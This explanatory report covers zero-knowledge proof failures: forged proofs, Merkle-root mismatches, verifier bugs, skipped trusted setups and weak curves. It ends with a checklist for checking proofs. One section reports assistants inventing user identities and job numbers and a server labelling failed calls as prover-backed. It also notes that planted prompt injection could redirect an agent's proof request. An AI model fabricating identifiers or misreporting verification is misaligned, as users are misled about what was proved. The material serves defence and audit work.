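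BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) explains that the circuit checked the multiplication but not its starting point. To illustrate with ordinary numbers, suppose the starting point must be 5 and the result must be 35, so only the key 7 works. A prover with the wrong key, 14, could start from 2.5 and still reach 35. Each wrong key gave a different serial number, so an attacker could have spent the same coin many times.

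The bug was live from May 2022 until June 2026. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby found it with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 one day after the model's release. His exploit created unlimited counterfeit coins on a local test network. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), counterfeits could not have increased the total supply because Zcash counts the coins entering and leaving each pool. They could still have left honest owners unable to withdraw their coins.

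Nobody can tell from the proofs whether an attacker used the flaw, because a forged proof looks just like a genuine one. Wilcox and colleagues think an attack is unlikely, mainly because expert reviewers had missed the bug for years. That is a reasonable guess, but it is weaker evidence than a record of whether the flaw was used.

A firm that discovered a similar mistake in its cap circuit would have the same problem, since its log contains commitments and proofs but no amounts. It should keep the amounts and blinding numbers in a private archive so that it could reopen the old commitments and look for oversized orders. An independent total, such as the cash that left the account each day, would provide a second check, much like Zcash's count.

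Correcting the circuit also changed the verification key, and Zcash had to upgrade its whole network. A verifier that accepts the old key after such a fix will still accept forged proofs.

### Two values that should have been one

In June 2026, an attacker stole about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a retired service for private payments on Ethereum. Halborn (2026) attributes the theft to a flaw that let the contract act on transactions other than those the proof covered. Aztec's developers had given up control of the contract, so nobody could repair it. Days later, another retired Aztec product lost about $2 million. Security researchers quoted in The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* found a different bug of the same general kind.

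Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* explains how one such theft worked. The withdrawal circuit used one Merkle root to check that a coin existed and took another as a public input, which the contract compared with the real root. The circuit did not require the two roots to be equal. The attacker built a fake tree of invented coins, proved that one of them was in it, and supplied the real root as the public input.

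The same mistake would defeat a proof that a hidden tool is on an approved list. A supplier could build its own tree containing a malicious tool, prove membership in that tree, and show the customer the auditor's genuine root. A reviewer should trace every public input through the circuit and confirm that each part of the proof uses that same value.

Surrounding software can also fail when the cryptography works. Fernandez (2026), in *zkLink Nova, una prueba forjada vacía su puente en Ethereum*, reports one such case, in which a service for moving funds between blockchains lost about $780,000 in a single transaction because the system's accounting of its own state failed.

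### Bugs in zkVMs and verifiers

A mistake in a zkVM's circuit can affect every program that runs on it. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* describes a missing constraint in RISC Zero that let a malicious prover "verify" that dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025, *Arguzz*) tested six zkVMs by running programs with known outputs and injecting faults, and found eleven bugs in three of them. One of the bugs, in RISC Zero, earned a $50,000 bounty although auditors had already examined the system.

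Other bugs come from leaving part of the public claim out of the hash that sets the challenge. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this mistake in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In the simplest cases, the verifier's test has the form $av + b = c$, where $v$ is the value missing from the hash and the other numbers are already fixed. If the test is $3v + 5 = 17$, the forger sets $v$ to 4 and passes, even if the claim is false.

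OtterSec shows that an attacker could use the flaw to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Each fix took one or two lines of code, and all six teams had made theirs by March 2026. OtterSec partly blames academic papers, because they usually describe a live exchange between prover and verifier and leave programmers to work out what to hash.

A library bug can also undermine a sound zkVM. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their AI auditor found such a bug in OpenVM. A library for checking a type of elliptic-curve equation accepted a value from the prover without testing it fully, so a malicious prover could make any such equation pass. OpenVM's proof system worked correctly, and a proof from an affected program would have had the expected image ID. The developers have since fixed the library.

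The verifier may be faulty. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 could accept invalid proofs when a checker passed certain formats directly to the native verifier. The range includes 6.3.1, the version used for the faster timings in *PP-Mark*. After such an update, a checker can run old proofs through the corrected verifier, but only if they kept the proofs and not just a note saying "passed".

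### What testing and formal verification catch

Automated tools test for under-constrained circuits by searching for two different results from the same input. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs 3 and 1 should produce 4, but 7 also satisfies the equations.

*SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) tested six such tools on 70 real bugs in circuits written in Circom, a popular language for the purpose. When the faulty code was isolated, the tools together found 32 of the bugs (45.7%). In complete projects, they found 11 of 56 (19.6%).

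These percentages exaggerate the drop, because 14 projects no longer compiled and the researchers left them out of the second test. Of the 56 bugs in both tests, the tools found 20 (36%) in the first and 11 (20%) in the second. They found every isolated case where a developer had assigned a value without constraining it, but none of the six flaws in a circuit's basic design. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is safe, though the tools are worth running because they find critical bugs.

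Formal verification can rule out a whole class of mistakes, but only in the parts it covers. Kolozyan and colleagues found that most zkVM verification efforts prove that the circuit matches the processor's instructions. The proofs for OpenVM assume that the method linking the parts of its circuit is sound. A proof checker will also accept a correct proof of a badly stated theorem, so people still have to read the theorems, as they do for FlashProve's Lean verifier. A buyer should ask which components a vendor has verified and whether the running code is the version in the proof.

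### When the agent requests the wrong proof

A valid proof from a correct circuit can still mislead a user if their agent ran the wrong circuit. Shanto and Ramanan studied this problem in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026), using an assistant for clinical research. A trial participant might write "prove my data is in KS", meaning the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions. The assistant then calls one of eight MCP tools connected to CoSMeTIC, a system that makes zkSNARK proofs about three kinds of statistical analysis. If the assistant picks the wrong analysis, the participant may receive a valid proof of something they didn't ask about.

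Shanto and Ramanan's tools are "skeptical" because they don't assume that the model's parameters are correct. The server can deal with a doubtful parameter in three ways:

- Validation: reject an invalid value and return an error.
- Completion: fill in a missing value from the server's own records.
- Override: ignore the model's value and use the recorded one.

The test suite had 82 queries, including ordinary requests, tasks with several steps, and impossible requests such as emailing the results. The main comparison used 75 of them, and the researchers ran each of these five times with every model in every configuration. The other seven tested whether the assistant could also verify a finished proof. The evaluation included more than 6,000 runs in total. The table gives the share of tasks completed in the main comparison.

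| Configuration | Qwen 3 32B | Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chat history, but no user identity | 70.2% | 65.1% | 54.9% |
| A*: as A, with the identity in the prompt and the latest job number as a fallback | 88.5% | 81.2% | 66.1% |
| B: no history; the server supplies the identity and the latest job number | 84.5% | 79.7% | 69.3% |
| C: as B, and the server looks up the type of proof | 90.3% | 80.5% | 68.1% |
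| D: as C, with fixed templates for most replies | 93.0% | 88.4% | 78.1% |

The gain from A to D is about 23 percentage points for each model. Much of it comes from the weak baseline, because the tools in A don't receive the user's identity, so most requests that need a login fail. Compared with A*, the full design adds 4.5 points for Qwen, 7.2 for Mistral and 12 for Llama.

Having the server supply the identity is still safer. In configuration A, Qwen invented a placeholder identity in 20 calls. Those calls failed because no such users existed, but an identity that matched a real person could have tied a proof to someone else's data.

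In configuration B, the tool for checking a job's status defaulted to one type of analysis whenever the model left the type out. Across four models, this sent 267 queries to the wrong prover. The model stopped after one failed call in 252 of them, and in 102 it reported to the user that the job didn't exist. Looking up the type from the stored job eliminated these errors in all three main models. The verification tool required the type instead of using a default, and its queries never went to the wrong prover. A tool should therefore return an error when it can't find a missing value, instead of assuming one.

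All 252 of those replies carried the label "[Backed by CoSMeTIC prover]" because the server added it whenever the model had called a tool, even if the call failed. If users could take a label to mean that verification succeeded, the server should add it only when that is true.

Llama made up the job number 12345 in 75 download requests. The server accepted the number but found no matching job, so every download failed. An override works only if the number the server uses to find the record is trustworthy.

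With Qwen, configurations C and D completed the full sequence of proving, checking the status, downloading and verifying in all five trials, but Mistral never completed it. The scoring of ordinary tasks is also somewhat generous because it checks for keywords, and five of seven fabricated replies passed.

Shanto and Ramanan identify a valid proof of the wrong test as a risk of the design, though they did not observe one. They also exclude prompt injection, attacks on the infrastructure and malicious tool responses, so the 93% figure covers a model's own mistakes but not attacks. An attacker who plants an instruction in the assistant's context could make it request the wrong analysis. The server could not correct a new request from its records, because only the user knows which analysis they wanted.

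The remedy is to show the user the exact statement to be proved, such as "your record was in the data for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test". Fixed code should write the statement, and the user should confirm it before proving starts. The recipient can then compare the proof's public inputs with that statement.

### A proof of inference doesn't measure effort

Gong, Liu and Li point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof of inference establishes that an answer satisfies the equations of a declared model with committed weights, but not how much computation the provider needed to get the answer. A dishonest provider could advertise a large model but choose private weights that make it no more capable or expensive to serve than a small one. The proofs would still be valid, even though the customer would be paying for extra size that contributes nothing.

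This affects models with secret weights, including those that FlashProve could cover, and is not a flaw in the proof system. If the weights are public, the customer can check that the commitment belongs to the genuine model.

Gong and colleagues tested the idea on a very small model and found that serving took no more computation than before, while proving took longer as the declared model grew, up to 4.8 times as long in their largest example. Proving usually takes far more computation than serving, so a provider that had to prove every reply could lose more money than it saved. The deception is most profitable when customers demand few proofs or pay much more for a larger model.

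Gong and colleagues consider several remedies, none of them complete:

- The provider could prove extra facts about its weights, such as that they aren't all zero. This adds a lot of proving work, and a determined provider could probably still find weights that pass.
- Auditors could send difficult prompts or test how the model behaves when parts of it are switched off. This makes cheating riskier but provides no guarantee.
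- Hardware attestation could show what actually ran, if the customer trusts the manufacturer.

Most customers would be better protected by paying for measured quality than for parameter counts. They can test the committed model on their own tasks and agree on a price based on the results. The proofs then show that later answers came from the same model.

### What a compromised setup allows

Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from a trusted setup, such as Groth16's, can forge proofs. They can't use those numbers to read the witness in someone else's honest proof, so a leaked setup endangers the verifier more than the prover.

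In February 2026, two services lost funds because their developers had skipped part of the setup. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains why this was fatal. A Groth16 proof consists of three curve points. In terms of the hidden numbers behind the points, the verifier checks that

$$A \times B = \alpha \times \beta + v \times \gamma + C \times \delta,$$

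where $A$, $B$ and $C$ come from the proof, $v$ depends on the public claim, and the Greek letters come from the setup. The final step of the setup is supposed to randomise $\delta$. Without that step, $\delta$ equals $\gamma$. A forger can then choose $C = -v$, which makes the last two terms cancel, and copy the points for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the public key to serve as $A$ and $B$. The check passes for any claim at all.

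Circom and snarkjs, a common toolkit, leave $\gamma$ and $\delta$ equal until somebody completes the setup. The privacy service Veil and the lottery service Foom both used the toolkit without completing this step. An attacker exploited the flaw to drain 2.9 ETH, about $5,000, from Veil. Friendly hackers used it to move about $1.4 million out of Foom before a thief could take it. A checker can detect this particular mistake by comparing the two values in the verification key.

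zkSecurity warns that an audit of the circuit might not have helped, because auditors often don't see the deployed keys. The danger is greater for agent tools that change often, because a hurried developer may skip one of the repeated setups. A checker should ask for the ceremony's public record and confirm that someone independent contributed. For a small circuit, a customer could simply take part.

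### Broken curves and quantum computers

Groth16, Bulletproofs and BBS+ signatures all rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. In the toy group from the Schnorr example, computing one means recovering the secret 7 from the public value 13. This is easy in such a small group, but the equivalent problem on a sound elliptic curve is infeasible for ordinary computers.

In December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation announced that BN254, a widely used curve, no longer offers that protection. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that today's computers can attack it, though Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. White, in *Assume it's cooked*, quotes the foundation's advice that the curve "should now be treated as insecure". The foundation hasn't disclosed the weakness or the cost of an attack. Justin Drake of the foundation saw a "material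 chance" that a single forged proof could drain Tornado Cash, a privacy service that held about $491 million. Nobody can change its contracts, so the foundation advised users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks.

The warning matters for agents because many Groth16 systems use BN254. RISC Zero and SP1 have used BN254 for their optional Groth16 step, and the ezkl toolkit behind NiyamAI has used it too. Chaliasos and colleagues note that a combined proof is only as strong as its weakest part. A checker who can handle a proof of a few hundred kilobytes or more should therefore ask for the hash-based proof produced before the Groth16 step.

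A large quantum computer would solve the discrete logarithm problem on every curve in common use. The table lists the risk of new forgeries separately from the risk of exposing old secrets.

| System | BN254 warning | Large quantum computer | Hidden values in old proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 on BN254 | Stop accepting new proofs | Could forge proofs | Stay hidden |
| Groth16 on other curves | Not named | Could forge proofs | Stay hidden |
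| Bulletproofs in Gopalakrishna's gateway | Not affected, because they use another curve | Could forge proofs | Stay hidden |
| BBS+ signatures | Depends on the curve | Could recover the issuer's key and sign anything | Stay hidden |
| Hash-based proofs | Not affected | Expected to resist forgery | Stay hidden if the hash remains secure |

An attacker who could compute discrete logarithms could recover Groth16's setup secrets from the public key, even if the setup ceremony had been run perfectly. The attacker could also open a Pedersen commitment to a second value, so a fund with this ability could use one order amount in the proof and later show an auditor a different one.

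Pedersen commitments would still be perfectly hiding. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge a new cap proof but couldn't learn the size of last year's orders from old proofs.

Old proofs lose value as evidence once an attack becomes practical, because nobody can tell whether a proof that first appears afterward is genuine. An auditor can still give weight to a proof that an outsider recorded before then, so a firm that wants to rely on its log for years should regularly send a hash of it to an outsider.

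In the proxy version of zkTLS, the verifier keeps a copy of the encrypted session, which poses a greater long-term privacy risk than the proof. If the session keys came from an ordinary elliptic-curve exchange, a future quantum computer could recover them and decrypt everything the prover had chosen to hide. The verifier should delete recordings it no longer needs, and sessions with long-lived secrets should use quantum-resistant key exchange where the server supports it.

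Replacing only the proof system may not be enough. A hash-based proof about a signed price list still depends on the signature, and most signatures today also rely on discrete logarithms or similar problems.

### A checklist for someone who receives a proof

Suppose the investor from the trading example receives a file with the message "this proves we kept to your limits". The investor, or an expert acting for them, should check six things, starting with the first two, which need little or no cryptography.

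1. Statement: Write the public inputs out as one sentence, with units, dates and the version of the rule. "Order 4417 was at most 1,000,000,000 cents" is a claim about one order, not about the quarter. Reject the proof if the sentence isn't the claim that the investor asked about.
2. Commitment origin: Find out who committed to the hidden value and which record it came from. Look for a signature from the order system or another source that the investor trusts. For an open model, recompute the commitment from the published weights. For a tool, ask who reviewed the definition, since a malicious tool can have perfectly accurate metadata.
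3. Verifier code: Get the verifier, and the verification key or image ID, from someone other than the prover. Look up security advisories for that exact version. Ask who audited the circuit, whether they saw the deployed key, and what has changed since. Make sure the verifier rejects test formats that contain no proof.
4. Freshness: Check that the proof includes the investor's own one-time number, or one from a gateway that records every number it has accepted. Any Merkle root should be the one that was current at the time of the order.
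5. Coverage: List what the proof leaves out. It may cover one token of a reply, one step of a run, or only the orders that passed through the gateway. Compare the number of proofs with an independent count, such as the broker's own list of trades.
6. Assumptions: Write down the curve, the hash function, the setup and any hardware that the proof depends on. Reject new proofs on BN254. If the proof has to convince someone in ten years, ask for a hash-based one and have an outsider record its hash today.
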